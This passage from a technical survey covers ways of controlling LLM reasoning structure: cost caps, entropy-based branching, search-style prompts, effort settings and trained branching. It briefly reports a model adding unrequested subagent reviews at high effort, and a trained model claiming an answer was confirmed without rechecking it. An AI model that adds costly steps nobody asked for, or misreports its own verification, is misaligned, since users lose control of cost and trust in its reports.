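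The threshold lowers the average number of attempts, while the cap of three still sets the maximum. If each attempt passes with probability q, independently of the others, a stage with at most k attempts uses (1 − (1 − q)ᵏ)/q of them on average. With q = 0.5 and k = 3, that is 1.75 attempts, or 58% of the maximum. The measured saving was similar. On 5,224 test papers, the dynamic graph cost 8.3 cents per abstract and the fixed graph 15.5 cents, at 2024 prices for a commercial model. The two graphs' abstracts overlapped with the real ones about equally (0.358 and 0.354 on a standard measure of shared words).

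Setting the threshold by running the fixed graph on 100 training papers would cost about $15.50 at those prices, which the savings would recover after about 216 abstracts.

The evidence for using any of these graphs is weaker than the main result suggests. In a follow-up on 100 papers with shorter inputs, a single chain-of-thought prompt scored 0.401 with the same model, slightly above the dynamic graph's 0.395 and the fixed graph's 0.382.

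### Branching when the model is uncertain

Other thresholds use the model's uncertainty about its next token. The usual measure is entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of each possible next token. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain, about 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely, and about 1.39 when four are. The program can read it only if it has access to the model's probabilities. The user sets the level that triggers branching, and the model's output determines whether and where it happens.

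*LLMs for Game Theory* (Banfi and Gamage, 2026) tests branching only under uncertainty in noughts and crosses, with a small 2023 model playing against a deliberately weak opponent. The user sets several entropy levels and the number of branches for each. With examples of similar positions in the prompt, a full tree search's wins exceeded its losses by 9.8% of games, and it took 188 model calls per game. Branching only under uncertainty scored 9.5% with 48 calls. The decimals are puzzling, since 100 games scored as +1, 0 or −1 can only average to a whole percentage, but the difference in calls is large enough to matter.

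High entropy can trigger branching unnecessarily, because entropy is also high when several moves are equally good, as on an empty board. Banfi and Gamage therefore turned branching off for the first move. Across 500 positions, higher entropy correlated only moderately with worse moves (a rank correlation of −0.47). In *Entropy-Tree* (2026), the program branches at an uncertain token only if a measure based on the model's attention weights also passes a set threshold.

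A fixed entropy threshold may not suit every problem. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a relative threshold in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*. Their program, GUARD, considers branching only where a new reasoning step begins, and branches if entropy there is higher than at 90% of the earlier tokens in the same run. The model then writes three continuations of up to 200 tokens: one as normal, one beginning "Wait," and one beginning "Let me reconsider:". The program keeps only the continuation with the lowest average entropy.

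In the small model that Zhu and colleagues studied, over 85% of the first wrong steps came in the first 30% of the reasoning, and more than a fifth of failed attempts could still reach the right answer from the last correct step. Branching was less useful late in the reasoning, so the program turns it off in the last fifth of a 10,000-token budget and ends the reasoning if the model writes "Wait". Without this late-stage control, average accuracy with a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 59.8% to 53.0%.

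Across eight benchmarks with a 32-billion-parameter model, GUARD averaged 71.3% with about 7,500 tokens per problem. Tree of Thoughts averaged 62.7% with about 16,300, and the model alone averaged 61.8% with about 6,600. On graduate-level science questions, however, GUARD scored slightly below the model alone. Unlike a fixed trigger, a relative one may also make the program branch where there is nothing to fix, because some tokens are more uncertain than the rest even in an easy run.

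### Setting limits from a cost ceiling

A user with a maximum budget per problem can calculate the limits from it. If the budget is 22 cents and calls average 0.2 cents in a few trial runs, including the cost of the prompt, the user can allow about 110 calls per problem.

1. Divide the ceiling by the price of a call. This gives 110 calls.
2. Set aside some calls for the final answer and for repairing unusable replies. Reserving 10 leaves 100.
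3. Divide by the number of calls each thought needs. If the model writes each thought in one call and rates it in another, the budget covers 50 thoughts.
4. Choose the depth from the task, then fit the width to what remains. A problem that takes four steps allows five candidates per thought and three kept per level, because 5 + 3 × 15 = 50.
5. Cap the length of each reply, and have the program check the remaining budget before every call. A program that checks only afterwards can overspend by a whole round of replies.

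For nested graphs, the formula for calls replaces steps 3 and 4. The published limits of three layers and three thoughts per layer could take 140 calls, which is too many. Three layers of two thoughts take at most (6 + 1)(3 + 6 + 2) = 77 calls. Later prompts tend to be longer, so the estimated price per call should be on the high side.

A limit that is too tight leaves sub-problems unfinished, and the final answer may not show it. In Adaptive Graph of Thoughts, the model writes a closing thought when the layers run out, whatever state the graph is in. At the deepest permitted level, it also answers every thought directly, however complex. The user therefore has to check the record for questions the model raised but never settled. The user can also rerun only the failed problems with the limit doubled. If many now succeed, the limit was too tight; if few do, the cause is probably the model's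 proposals or the scoring.

Repetition is the clearest sign that a limit is too loose. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*, examined a search on school mathematics problems that kept 20 candidates and generated 20 continuations from each. Most pairs of continuations from the same point scored above 0.95 on a measure of similarity in meaning whose maximum is 1. The more similar the continuations were, the fewer different answers they led to. Comparing the text of thoughts is a better check for repetition than comparing their titles. In the quasar example, some titles appear in both nested graphs, but Pandey and colleagues argue that the contents probably differ because the second graph had the first one's answer to work from.

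Scores can rise even when the limit on attempts is too high. When Ning, Zhao and colleagues raised the number of attempts per stage from 3 to 15, the cost rose fivefold. The program chose drafts by their overlap with the paper's introduction, and that score rose from 0.448 to 0.530. Overlap with the real abstract, which the program could not see, went from 0.481 to 0.478.

Huang and colleagues reduce both the number of thoughts kept and the number of continuations wherever the candidates at a step are nearly alike. In the most favourable case, a 32-billion-parameter model used about 14,000 tokens per problem instead of 134,000, and accuracy rose from 88% to 89%. The saving depends on how wasteful the original limits were. In a leaner search with an 8-billion-parameter model, the same rule saved 17% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

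## Steering structure with examples, instructions and effort settings

Numerical limits work when a program runs between thoughts and can count them. When the model writes a whole solution in a single reply, the user has to influence its structure beforehand, using worked examples, instructions, and settings that affect how much the model reasons.

### Showing the model a search

A worked example in the prompt, called an in-context example, shows the model how to structure its reasoning as well as how to solve the problem. In chain-of-thought prompting, the examples contain only the steps that lead to the answer, so the model usually writes a chain. The examples in *Algorithm of Thoughts* (Sel, Al-Tawaha and colleagues, 2023) also include dead ends. In its Game of 24 examples, the solution starts with one operation, lists what the remaining numbers can make, and goes back to try a different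 first operation if nothing makes 24. The model then writes a similar search for a new puzzle in one reply.

A shorter prompt in the same style, with three numbers instead of four, could look like this:

```
Make 24 from the numbers, using each once with + - * /

Numbers: 8 5 2
1. Try 8 + 5 = 13. Left: 13, 2. Results: 15, 11, 26, 6.5. No.
2. Go back. Try 5 - 2 = 3. Left: 8, 3. Results: 11, 5, 24. Yes.
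Answer: 8 * (5 - 2) = 24

Numbers: 10 4 2
```

The worked search is a small tree with two branches from the original numbers. One ends at 13 and 2, and the other continues through 8 and 3 to the answer. A chain-of-thought example would have only the second branch.

The example suggests that each step is one operation, that the search finishes one branch before starting another, and that it stops at 24. A user of Tree of Thoughts would write these rules into a program, but the example doesn't guarantee that the model will follow them. Given 10, 4 and 2, the model might go straight to 10 × 2 + 4, skip a combination, make an arithmetic mistake, or keep searching after finding 24.

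Branches written in a single reply are also less separate than they look. In Tree of Thoughts, the program leaves abandoned branches out of later prompts. In a single reply, the model can draw on everything it has written so far, including dead ends, which Sel and colleagues consider an advantage. Fricke and colleagues define an edge as linking a thought to any other that it may have influenced. By that definition, every earlier thought in the reply has an edge to every later one. The tree describes how the text is laid out, which may differ from how the model used it.

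### How closely the model follows the example

Sel and colleagues found that GPT-4 solved 71% of the 100 games that Yao and colleagues used when it was given search-style examples. This was about as many as with Tree of Thoughts and far more than with chain-of-thought examples. With search-style examples, GPT-4 used one call and about 1,000 output tokens per game, while Tree of Thoughts used about 109 calls and 5,500 tokens.

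The 29 failures show what the user gave up by having no program in the loop:

- In nine games, the model ran out of tokens before it found a solution.
- In three, it found a solution and kept searching without reporting it.
- In four, it had the right steps but wrote the final expression incorrectly.
- The other 13 included mistakes in arithmetic.

The model sometimes failed to stop the search at 24 or to assemble the expression, both of which a few lines of code could have done. When Sel and colleagues corrected these failures by hand, the success rate rose to 78%. In crosswords, the model also had to keep track of the board in its own text, whereas Tree of Thoughts uses code for this, and it often misread which letters were already in place. Even so, it got 52% of the words right in two calls, compared with 46.5% for Tree of Thoughts in more than 200.

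The length of the examples affects how long the model searches. In the printed prompt's ten examples, the search succeeds on its first, second or third opening operation. Shortening the examples made the model's own searches shorter, and adding three to five extra failed openings to each example made them longer. A version with very short searches still solved 48% of the games. Users can change the typical search length through the examples, but they cannot set a maximum.

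The model did not copy the search procedure exactly. It visited fewer positions than a conventional depth-first search because it tended to try promising operations first. Sel and colleagues attribute this tendency to the model's own intuition, but it may have come partly from the examples, which the researchers based on their own attempts at the puzzles, including what they chose to try first.

Examples can also influence the model in ways the user didn't intend. In a separate test, Sel and colleagues asked an older OpenAI model for simple sums such as 11 − 2, after a series of correct equations that all came to 10. The more of these equations they added, the less likely the model was to give the right answer. Their Game of 24 prompt also contains errors. One example gives 11 + 1 as 29 instead of 12, and several list negative results although the instructions rule out operations that produce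 them. Sel and colleagues did not measure whether these errors did any harm.

Whether examples work depends on the model. With the search-style prompt, Claude 3 solved 68% of the games and Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 55%, but GPT-3.5 Turbo solved only 3%, no more than with chain-of-thought examples. It reached 63% after further training on 900 worked searches, but that goes beyond prompting because it changes the model.

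A plain instruction can convey a simple structure without examples. For creative writing, Sel and colleagues told GPT-4 to draft five plans, choose the most promising, write the story and then refine it, all in one reply. GPT-4 also rated the stories, giving them 7.58 out of 10, compared with 7.56 for Tree of Thoughts and 6.93 for chain-of-thought prompting. On school mathematics problems, a similar instruction to propose three strategies and pick one scored 89%, only slightly above the 86% for a single chain.

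### Naming the kinds of step

A user who wants more control over each step can list the kinds of step available and have a program restrict the model to them. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026) calls the listed kinds of step "action templates". Its system builds a tree using several model calls, so it loses the efficiency of a single reply.

One of their tasks is to argue for a ban on single-use plastics. The user defines two sets of options, one for the subtopic of a step and one for its rhetorical structure. Each round then goes as follows:

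1. The controller, here a language model, reads the argument so far and picks several combinations to try, such as "success of existing bans" with "exemplification". It can also pick an action that ends the reasoning.
2. For each combination, the program writes the beginning of the next step: a note about the subtopic, followed by the words "For example".
3. The model has to continue from those words. Supplying the start of a reply in this way is called prefilling.
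4. A scorer rates the results, and the program keeps the best for the next round.

The user defines the kinds of steps available, and the model chooses which to use and in what order. In a test with 1,000 arguments of three steps each, a judging model found the chosen structure in 99.7% of steps and the chosen subtopic in 87.8%. The gap arose because the program forced the structure by supplying each step's opening words but only suggested the subtopic in a note. The 99.7% figure is less impressive than it sounds, since a step that begins "For example" already looks like an example.

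Listing the same options in an ordinary prompt had a weaker effect than enforcing them with templates. In a creative-writing test with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, Bamberger and colleagues collected eight replies per prompt and counted how many were meaningfully different. At a middle temperature setting, the average was 4.57 with enforced templates, 3.33 with a chain-of-thought prompt that listed the options, and 2.76 with Tree of Thoughts given the same list. The enforced version also had the highest quality scores, so the extra variety did not come from worse writing.

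Because the program records every choice, a user can also learn which sequences of steps work. Bamberger and colleagues fitted a statistical model to past arguments and used it to pick promising sequences that the system had not yet tried. Arguments that followed these sequences beat arguments that followed randomly chosen sequences in 78.7% of comparisons between texts of similar length. A user could therefore let the controller choose at first and later impose the sequences that did best.

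The method has two limits that matter for graphs. It can only add a step to an existing line of reasoning, so it cannot revise an earlier thought. It also depends on prefilling, which Bamberger and colleagues note is unavailable in the closed commercial interfaces for GPT, Claude and Gemini.

### Instructions about the form of reasoning

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out their reasoning before the visible answer. A user might try to shape that reasoning with instructions, for example by asking for numbered steps. Several experiments have tested such instructions, but they provide only indirect evidence about graphs because the instructions concern wording and layout rather than branches or merges.

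*ReasonIF* (2025) tested whether open models, including GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, followed six kinds of instruction about the language, format and length of their reasoning. Even the best model complied in fewer than 25% of its reasoning texts, and compliance fell further on harder tasks. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* (2026) introduced a similar test, CoT-Control, and found that models largely failed to follow instructions in their reasoning that they readily followed in their final answers, though larger models did better.

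Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, drew on both tests to find out why. They used eight instructions: number every sentence, begin every sentence with a marker such as "BEEP", end every sentence with a marker, avoid a certain word, avoid the first person, write in capitals, write in Spanish, and replace certain letters with digits. The questions were multiple-choice, mostly about common sense or school science. For most instructions, the score is the share of sentences or letters that complied.

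They also tested worked examples, placed either in the user's message or in an earlier exchange that the model could read. The table gives the average score across the eight instructions.

| Model | Instruction only | Example in the message | Example as an earlier exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 5% | 15% | 13% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7% | 27% | 15% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 50% | 60% | 64% |

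GLM-5.2, with 753 billion parameters, is by far the largest of the four models. Examples helped every model on average, but three still did not do most of what the user asked.

Numbering sentences is the closest of the eight to marking out separate thoughts. The two Qwen models and OLMo scored between 0% and 2% on it, with or without examples. GLM-5.2 scored 79% with the instruction alone, 85% with an example in the message, and 68% with an example as an earlier exchange. Including an example in the message lowered GLM-5.2's score for avoiding a certain word even more, from 49% to 23%.

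How well a model follows one instruction does little to predict how well it will follow another. In a wider comparison of twelve open models, Qwen3.6-27B scored 96% for reasoning in Spanish and 6% for numbering its sentences. Users would have to test each instruction they rely on with the specific model they use.

Van Deventer and colleagues trace much of the problem to the first word. The probability that Qwen3-32B and OLMo began their reasoning with "Okay" was above 99% without instructions and still above 98% with them. Once a model has opened in its usual way, it may continue in the same style. When the researchers banned "Okay" and "Alright" as the first word, average compliance rose from 8% to 25% for Qwen3-32B and from 3% to 23% for OLMo. Adding an example to the message as well raised it to 49% and 37%.

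Prefilling a single compliant token had an even larger effect on some instructions. It raised Qwen3-32B's score for numbered sentences from 0% to 79%. But the same prefill lowered GLM-5.2's score from 77% to 5%, so the method is not reliable. It also didn't help much when the instruction was to avoid a certain word.

Both methods require control over individual tokens, which many commercial interfaces don't allow. Users without that control can ask for the structure in the visible answer, where models follow instructions much better and a program can check the result. But by then the model has already reasoned in a form the user didn't set, so a neat tree in the answer may describe a solution the model reached some other way. Whether written reasoning reflects the real process is a separate problem.

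### From token budgets to effort levels

Commercial interfaces also have settings for the amount of reasoning. In late 2025, Anthropic offered two for its Claude Opus 4.5 model. A token budget set the maximum number of tokens the model could use for reasoning. An effort level, then in beta, made the model use more or fewer tokens of every kind.

Anthropic then phased out the budget, which Amazon Web Services lists as required on Claude Opus 4.5, deprecated on Opus 4.6 and unsupported on Opus 4.7. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it told developers that the budget had "no direct replacement". According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, requests to the current Claude Fable 5.2 return an error if they set a budget, turn reasoning off or prefill the reply.

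Adaptive thinking replaces manual control by letting the model decide, for each request, whether to reason first and for how long. The user can still choose among five effort levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. According to Anthropic's documentation from mid-2026, the model skips reasoning on simple tasks at low, almost always reasons at high, and has no constraint on reasoning depth at max. Anthropic's *Effort*, the current reference page, calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", so a hard problem can still lead to a lot of reasoning at a low level.

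Google made a similar change. Earlier Gemini models had an adjustable thinking budget, but Basu Mallick and Schmid (2025), in *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3*, announced a "thinking level" for Gemini 3 and later models. Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers models up to Gemini 3.8, says that the models by default adjust how much they reason to the complexity of the request. OpenAI's models also adapt the amount to the task at every level of their effort setting, which "guides the model on how much to think".

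The budget set a maximum, and the model used as much of it as it needed. An effort level doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of reasoning. Anthropic warns that the same level produces a different amount on Claude Sonnet 5.5 than on Sonnet 5. A request that doesn't specify effort runs at medium on Claude Opus 5.5 and at high on Fable 5.2, so changing only the model's name can change the cost and the results.

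Prompt instructions have become less effective at controlling how much a model reasons. The mid-2026 documentation recommended adding "Answer directly without deliberating." to suppress reasoning on a given request. In Anthropic's tests, such a line usually worked on Fable 5.1 but did not stop Fable 5.2 from reasoning at medium effort or above. Anthropic now advises developers to delete these lines and lower the effort level instead.

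Effort settings can change the structure of the reasoning indirectly, but a user cannot specify three branches or a merge by choosing "high". At the higher effort levels in a coding product, Anthropic observed Fable 5.2 starting subagents (separate runs of a model) to review its own work, which Fable 5.1 had not done on the same tasks. These reviews add steps that the user never requested, and subagents can account for a large part of a session's cost.

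### Hard caps and soft guidance

All three companies provide a hard cap alongside the effort setting. The cap covers the reasoning and the visible answer together.

| | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | Google, Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft guidance | Effort, five levels, default high | Reasoning effort; the model rejects "none" | Thinking level: low, medium or high, default medium |
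| Hard cap | `max_tokens` | `max_output_tokens` | `max_output_tokens` |

A hard token cap limits the bill but doesn't make the model shorten its reasoning to fit. Google describes its cap as a cutoff that doesn't change how the model allocates its reasoning. If a reply reaches the cap while the model is still reasoning, the user can pay for the reasoning tokens and receive no answer. OpenAI therefore suggests that developers reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when they first try its models. If replies stop early, Anthropic recommends raising the cap where the task needed the reasoning and lowering the effort setting where it didn't.

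Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens, so a cap of 4,096 tokens limits the output cost of one request to about 16 cents. The cap applies to each request separately, so if the model uses tools and each result triggers another request, the total cost is limited only if the user also limits the number of requests.

With this cap on every call, the fixed 51-call graph for sorting 64 numbers would cost at most $8.36 for output, whatever the effort level. The user would still control the order of the calls and what each one receives, but within each call the model could reason briefly, at length, or until it hit the cap and returned nothing for the parser to read.

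The user would also see little of that inner reasoning. OpenAI does not return the reasoning text, Anthropic returns a summary or nothing, and Google returns only the final output unless the user requests summaries. All three report how many tokens the reasoning used, but the user cannot inspect its structure.

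## Letting the model add nodes, edges and sub-graphs

A user can let the model choose the graph's structure and still see it if a program collects the graph from the model piece by piece. Adaptive Graph of Thoughts does this by prompting the model for a few thoughts at a time. Other systems train a model to write branches or whole graphs itself, and the training gives the developer some control over their shape.

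### Who decides at each step

In this system, a thought starts as a question or sub-task and gets its answer later. The algorithm that Pandey and colleagues published builds the graph in layers.

| Step | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Limits | Before the run, someone caps the layers, the thoughts per layer and the nesting depth | User |
| 2. First layer | The model reads the question and writes thoughts, plus a strategy stating what the layer is for | Model, up to the cap; the program allows no edges yet |
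| 3. Later layers | The model reads the graph so far and writes new thoughts, a new strategy, and edges from earlier thoughts | Model, up to the cap |
| 4. Final thought | If the model marks a new thought as final, it answers that thought and the graph ends | Model |
| 5. Complexity check | The model rates each remaining thought as complex (1) or simple (0) | Model, until the nesting cap makes every thought count as simple |
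| 6. Simple thought | The model answers it directly | Model |
| 7. Complex thought | The program runs the whole procedure again with this thought as the question, and the result becomes its answer | Model, within the same caps |
| 8. No final thought | When the layers run out, the model writes a closing thought and answers it | User's cap forces the ending; the model writes it |

The programmer still controls which operations exist. For example, the model can't add a step that answers the same thought five times and takes a vote.

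Every thought the model proposes gets an answer and stays in the graph, where later steps can build on it. The algorithm doesn't score or drop any thoughts. Pandey and colleagues warn that a system that keeps processing its own replies can amplify a wrong one.

The edges may also be incomplete, because they show only the dependencies the model declared. In the formal definition, the answering step receives the whole current graph, so a thought may draw on others that have no edge to it.

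### The quasar question

Pandey and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a question from GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. In the question, a quasar's spectrum peaks at about 790 nanometres and drops sharply at shorter wavelengths. The task is to calculate the quasar's distance, given standard values for the expansion and contents of the universe.

A physicist would probably recognise the peak as light that hydrogen emitted at 121.6 nanometres. The expansion of the universe has stretched it by a factor of 6.5, which corresponds to a redshift of 5.5 and a distance of about 8 gigaparsecs.

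The run went as follows:

1. The model wrote three thoughts for the first layer. It rated one, "flux and distance analysis", as complex, and answered the other two directly.
2. The program opened a nested graph for the complex thought. The model filled two layers, answered every thought in them directly, and ended with a final thought about consolidating the findings on peak flux.
3. In the second layer of the main graph, the model wrote a single thought, with edges from all three thoughts in the first layer. It rated this one as complex too, and the program opened another nested graph.
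4. In the third layer, the model wrote one thought, marked it as final, and answered 8 gigaparsecs.

The answer is correct, but the explanation is weak. It cites a "consensus" and the typical distances of such quasars, but doesn't name the hydrogen line or give a redshift. A model can pick the right option on a multiple-choice question this way without doing the calculation.

### What the tests found

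With OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, the graph raised accuracy on the 198 hardest GPQA questions ("GPQA Diamond") from 37.4% to 49.5%, compared with 38.6% for chain-of-thought prompting. With the larger gpt-4o, accuracy rose 18.2 percentage points, from 39.4% to 57.6%. The paper's headline figure of 46.2% is the relative increase for gpt-4o.

Those results come from a version of the test with the answer options shuffled. In the unshuffled version, where the first option is always correct, gpt-4o-mini scored 54.6% with direct prompting and 55.1% with the graph, a difference of one question. Shuffling lowered the score by 17 points with direct prompting and by fewer than 6 with the graph. The model evidently tends to pick the first option, which inflates its unshuffled score, so the shuffled test is the better measure. The smaller drop with the graph also suggests that part of its benefit may be a weaker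 bias towards the first option.

In the Game of 24, accuracy went from 10% to 50%, but Pandey and colleagues used only the 20 hardest puzzles, so the number solved rose from two to ten. With so few puzzles, the true success rate behind the 50% could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 73%.

Three other tests used questions that require combining facts from several passages or tables. The results depend on how the answers are marked:

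| Test | Exact match: direct prompting | Exact match: graph | Model-judged: direct prompting | Model-judged: graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 54% | 51% | 72% | 80% |
| MoreHopQA | 41% | 49% | 55% | 72% |
| HybridQA | 55% | 45% | 68% | 84% |

Exact match requires the same wording as the reference answer, so it rejects "16 December, 1770" if the reference is "12-16-1770". The model judge accepts both. The graph may produce longer or differently worded answers, which would make exact match too harsh. But the judge was gpt-4o-mini, the same model that wrote the answers, and it could be too lenient. On HybridQA the two measures move in opposite directions, by 10 and 16 points. A person would have to read the disputed answers to determine which measure is more accurate.

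On crosswords, the graph method got 11.1% of words right, compared with 2.5% for direct prompting. An earlier method by the same group, in which the model repeatedly questions and revises its own answer, got 11.0%. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that any sufficiently persistent method might do as well on this task.

The model varied the structure with the task. It rated the largest share of thoughts as complex in the Game of 24, followed by GPQA and crosswords, and a smaller share in the tests that involved looking up facts. These differences show that the complexity check responds to the problem, but not that the nested graphs improved the answers.

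Pandey and colleagues' procedure beat a single reply from gpt-4o-mini, but their results don't show how much of the gain came from letting the model choose the structure. They didn't compare their system with a fixed graph on the same tasks, or with a simpler method given a similar number of calls, such as sampling many separate chains and taking the most common answer.

### A second test with a stronger model

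*RouteGoT* (Liu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) ran the same method with Qwen3-30B, allowing graphs up to three levels deep with up to five branches. The table gives accuracy in both studies, with model-judged scores for the three fact-finding tests.

| Test | gpt-4o-mini: direct | gpt-4o-mini: chain | gpt-4o-mini: graph | Qwen3-30B: direct | Qwen3-30B: chain | Qwen3-30B: graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
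| GPQA, shuffled | 37.4% | 38.6% | 49.5% | 41.4% | 63.1% | 64.6% |
| HotpotQA | 72% | 75% | 80% | 81% | 86% | 72% |
| MoreHopQA | 55% | 63% | 72% | 26% | 68% | 70% |
| HybridQA | 68% | 64% | 84% | 67% | 84% | 84% |
| Game of 24 (different puzzles) | 10% | 20% | 50% | 27% | 58% | 74% |
| Crossword words | 2.5% | 3.0% | 11.1% | 6.0% | 13.5% | 3.5% |

With the newer model, the graph lost most of its advantage over a chain. It was clearly better only in the Game of 24, where it used about 18,400 output tokens per puzzle and the chain used about 1,900. On GPQA it scored 1.5 points above the chain, using roughly two and a half times as many tokens. On HotpotQA it scored 14 points below the chain, using six times as many.

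A likely reason is that Qwen3-30B already reasons at length when prompted for a chain, averaging nearly 5,000 tokens per GPQA question, so a program that makes it break up the problem adds less. The comparison deserves some caution because Liu, Hao and colleagues ran the graph in their own software and were presenting a competing system. Their system uses small trained networks to decide whether each thought needs a direct answer, a chain or further splitting. It scored 65.7% on GPQA with about 3,400 tokens and 88% on HotpotQA with about 600. These results suggest that the adaptive graph was expanding many thoughts that didn't need it.

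If the budget runs out while some thoughts are still unanswered, their software marks those thoughts as unsolved in the prompt for the final answer, so that the model is less likely to invent the missing results.

This study doesn't make the missing comparison either. One of its baselines is called Graph of Thoughts, but it builds its graph during the run because Liu, Hao and colleagues considered hand-designed graphs impractical for such varied questions. Sorting or set intersection would be a fairer test, since hand-designed graphs already exist for those tasks.

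### Rewriting the plan during the run

Unlike the original Graph of Thoughts software, Framework of Thoughts allows a step to change the plan during the run. It is software for building reasoning schemes rather than a scheme itself, and Fricke and colleagues define an operation in it as a function

o: 𝒟* × Gˣ → 𝒟* × Gˣ,

where 𝒟* is the set of possible lists of thoughts and Gˣ is the set of possible plans. An operation takes some thoughts and the current plan, and returns new thoughts and a plan that it may have changed.

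When operations run at the same time, this freedom can make the result depend on which finishes first, as when one branch deletes a later step while another adds a connection to it. Fricke and colleagues prevent this by restricting what each operation can change. An operation cannot change its ancestors, the steps it depends on, which have already finished. It can change its exclusive descendants, the later steps that can be reached from the rest of the graph only through it, but later steps that other branches also lead to are protected.

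Suppose the plan sorts two halves of a list in parallel and then merges them. While the program is processing the left half, the sorting operation there could:

- insert a repair step after itself;
- redirect the connection into the merge so that it starts from the repair step.

It could not:

- change the split, which has already happened;
- remove the merge or anything after it, because the right half also leads there;
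- see the operations that are sorting the right half.

These rules don't specify who makes the change. An operation is Python code that the user writes. The code may apply the user's own rule, such as adding a repair step when it counts more than two mistakes, or turn a reply from the model into new steps.

In ProbTree, a 2023 question-answering scheme that Fricke and colleagues rebuilt in their software, the model breaks a question into a tree of sub-questions, following about 15 examples in the prompt. "Are both Superdrag and Collective Soul rock bands?" becomes one question about each band. A sub-question can also refer to the answer to an earlier one, as when the model must identify a television series before it can count the episodes. The model chooses the sub-questions and how they connect, but the program then follows a fixed procedure for all of them. It has the model answer with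 and without retrieved documents, combines answers up the tree, and keeps the answer with the highest confidence.

Fricke and colleagues tested three schemes in six scheme-task combinations. Running independent operations in parallel and reusing stored replies made them 1.9 to 35.4 times faster, and 10.7 times faster on average. The largest gain was for Tree of Thoughts in the Game of 24, where the average time per puzzle fell from 782 seconds to 22. Running operations in parallel was enough to cut it to 31 seconds. Reusing replies lowered costs by 14% to 46% in three of the six cases and made no difference in the others. Reuse helps when the same prompt comes up repeatedly, as when different puzzles leave the same numbers.

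These results don't show whether a model-generated graph is more accurate than a fixed one. Graph of Thoughts kept its fixed plan, Tree of Thoughts and ProbTree only partly changed theirs, and the speed comparisons were between each scheme and a slower version of itself. Automatic tuning raised accuracy in the Game of 24 from 63% to 66%, but only by changing numerical settings, as with sorting. Fricke and colleagues leave tests of fully automatic schemes to others.

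### Teaching a model when to branch

In all these systems, a program outside the model controls the run. A developer can instead train the model to create branches as it writes. In *Parallel-R1*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model, on mathematics problems.

The trained model starts by reasoning in a single chain. At any point it can write a tag that opens a parallel block. The program then pauses the chain and has the model write several separate paths at once, then a summary that merges them. After that, the chain continues. The model decides whether and where to branch and what each path explores, but every parallel block has the same structure of a fork followed by a merge.

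Training had three stages:

1. The model learned the format from worked examples. Another model wrote these examples, and it produced the right format for about 84% of school-level problems but for none of the harder ones, so the training examples covered only easy mathematics.
2. The model then practised on the same easy problems through reinforcement learning, in which it writes several answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. An answer earned +1 if it was correct and contained at least one parallel block, and −1 otherwise, so a correct answer without branches counted as a failure.
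3. On harder problems, only the correctness of the final answer counted.

This model averaged 48.9% across four mathematics tests, and 27.3% of its answers contained a parallel block. The same base model scored 45.1% after ordinary reinforcement learning on the harder problems. The gain is a modest 3.8 points, or 8.4% of the baseline score, which is the figure the paper reports.

The paths in this version can still influence each other, because the model can read one path while writing the next. Zheng and colleagues built another version that blocks this, so that each path can use only the shared text before the fork and its own words. There, the absence of an edge between two paths reflects what the model could actually read. It also made a good place to test the rewards, which varied while the architecture stayed the same:

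| What training rewarded | Answers with a parallel block | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 13.6% | 17.7% | 18.3% | 69.7% | 82.6% |
| Parallel blocks | 80.3% | 17.7% | 15.2% | 59.4% | 81.7% |
| Alternating between the two | 63.0% | 19.0% | 16.3% | 67.5% | 84.5% |

In the alternating scheme, four-fifths of the training steps rewarded only correctness. In the remaining fifth, a correct answer with a parallel block earned 1.2, a correct answer without one earned 1.0, and anything else earned −1.0. This small bonus raised the share of branching answers from 13.6% to 63.0%, while average accuracy hardly changed (47.1% and 46.8%). The developer's choice of reward had a large effect on the structure of the reasoning but little effect on accuracy, except when training rewarded the branches directly and accuracy fell.

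Rewards also affected where the model branched, which nobody had specified. Early in training, it tended to branch near the start of a solution, and later it branched closer to the end. Zheng and colleagues interpret this as a shift from exploring possible solutions to checking an answer the model already has, since early exploration can introduce mistakes.

Their printed examples support the change in timing better than the claim about checking. In both, the problem is to add up the number bases b above 9 in which 17 divides 97. The bases are 21 and 49, so the answer is 70. The early model forked into two methods, and only one found the bases. The late model solved the problem in a single chain and then opened a parallel block. In one path it noted that the digits were valid, and in the other that it would be simpler to compute the remainder "as above". It didn't work the answer out again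 in either path, but its summary described the result as confirmed.

Zheng and colleagues also tried encouraging branches only temporarily, using the alternating reward for 200 steps and then rewarding only correctness. The model branched less and less, but its accuracy on AIME 2025 rose to a peak of 25.6%. That figure is the best point on a training curve, so it probably overstates the benefit. Still, the result suggests that a developer might use branching to improve a model and then release a version that seldom branches.

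### Rewarding the shape of a graph

Parallel-R1 rewarded the presence of a branch, while Liu, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Reasoning Paradigm*, rewarded the shape of the whole graph. Their model writes its reasoning as numbered nodes and lists each node's parents, the earlier nodes it builds on. It also gives each step one of seven labels: known, generate, aggregate, refine, reflect, reverse (work backwards from the goal) or associate (recall a similar problem).

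The model first learned this format from about 52,000 examples in mathematics and programming. A larger model had solved these problems in ordinary text, and another had translated the solutions into graphs, following the researchers' rules. Reinforcement learning then used five scores, each between 0 and 1:

| Score | How the program calculates it | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
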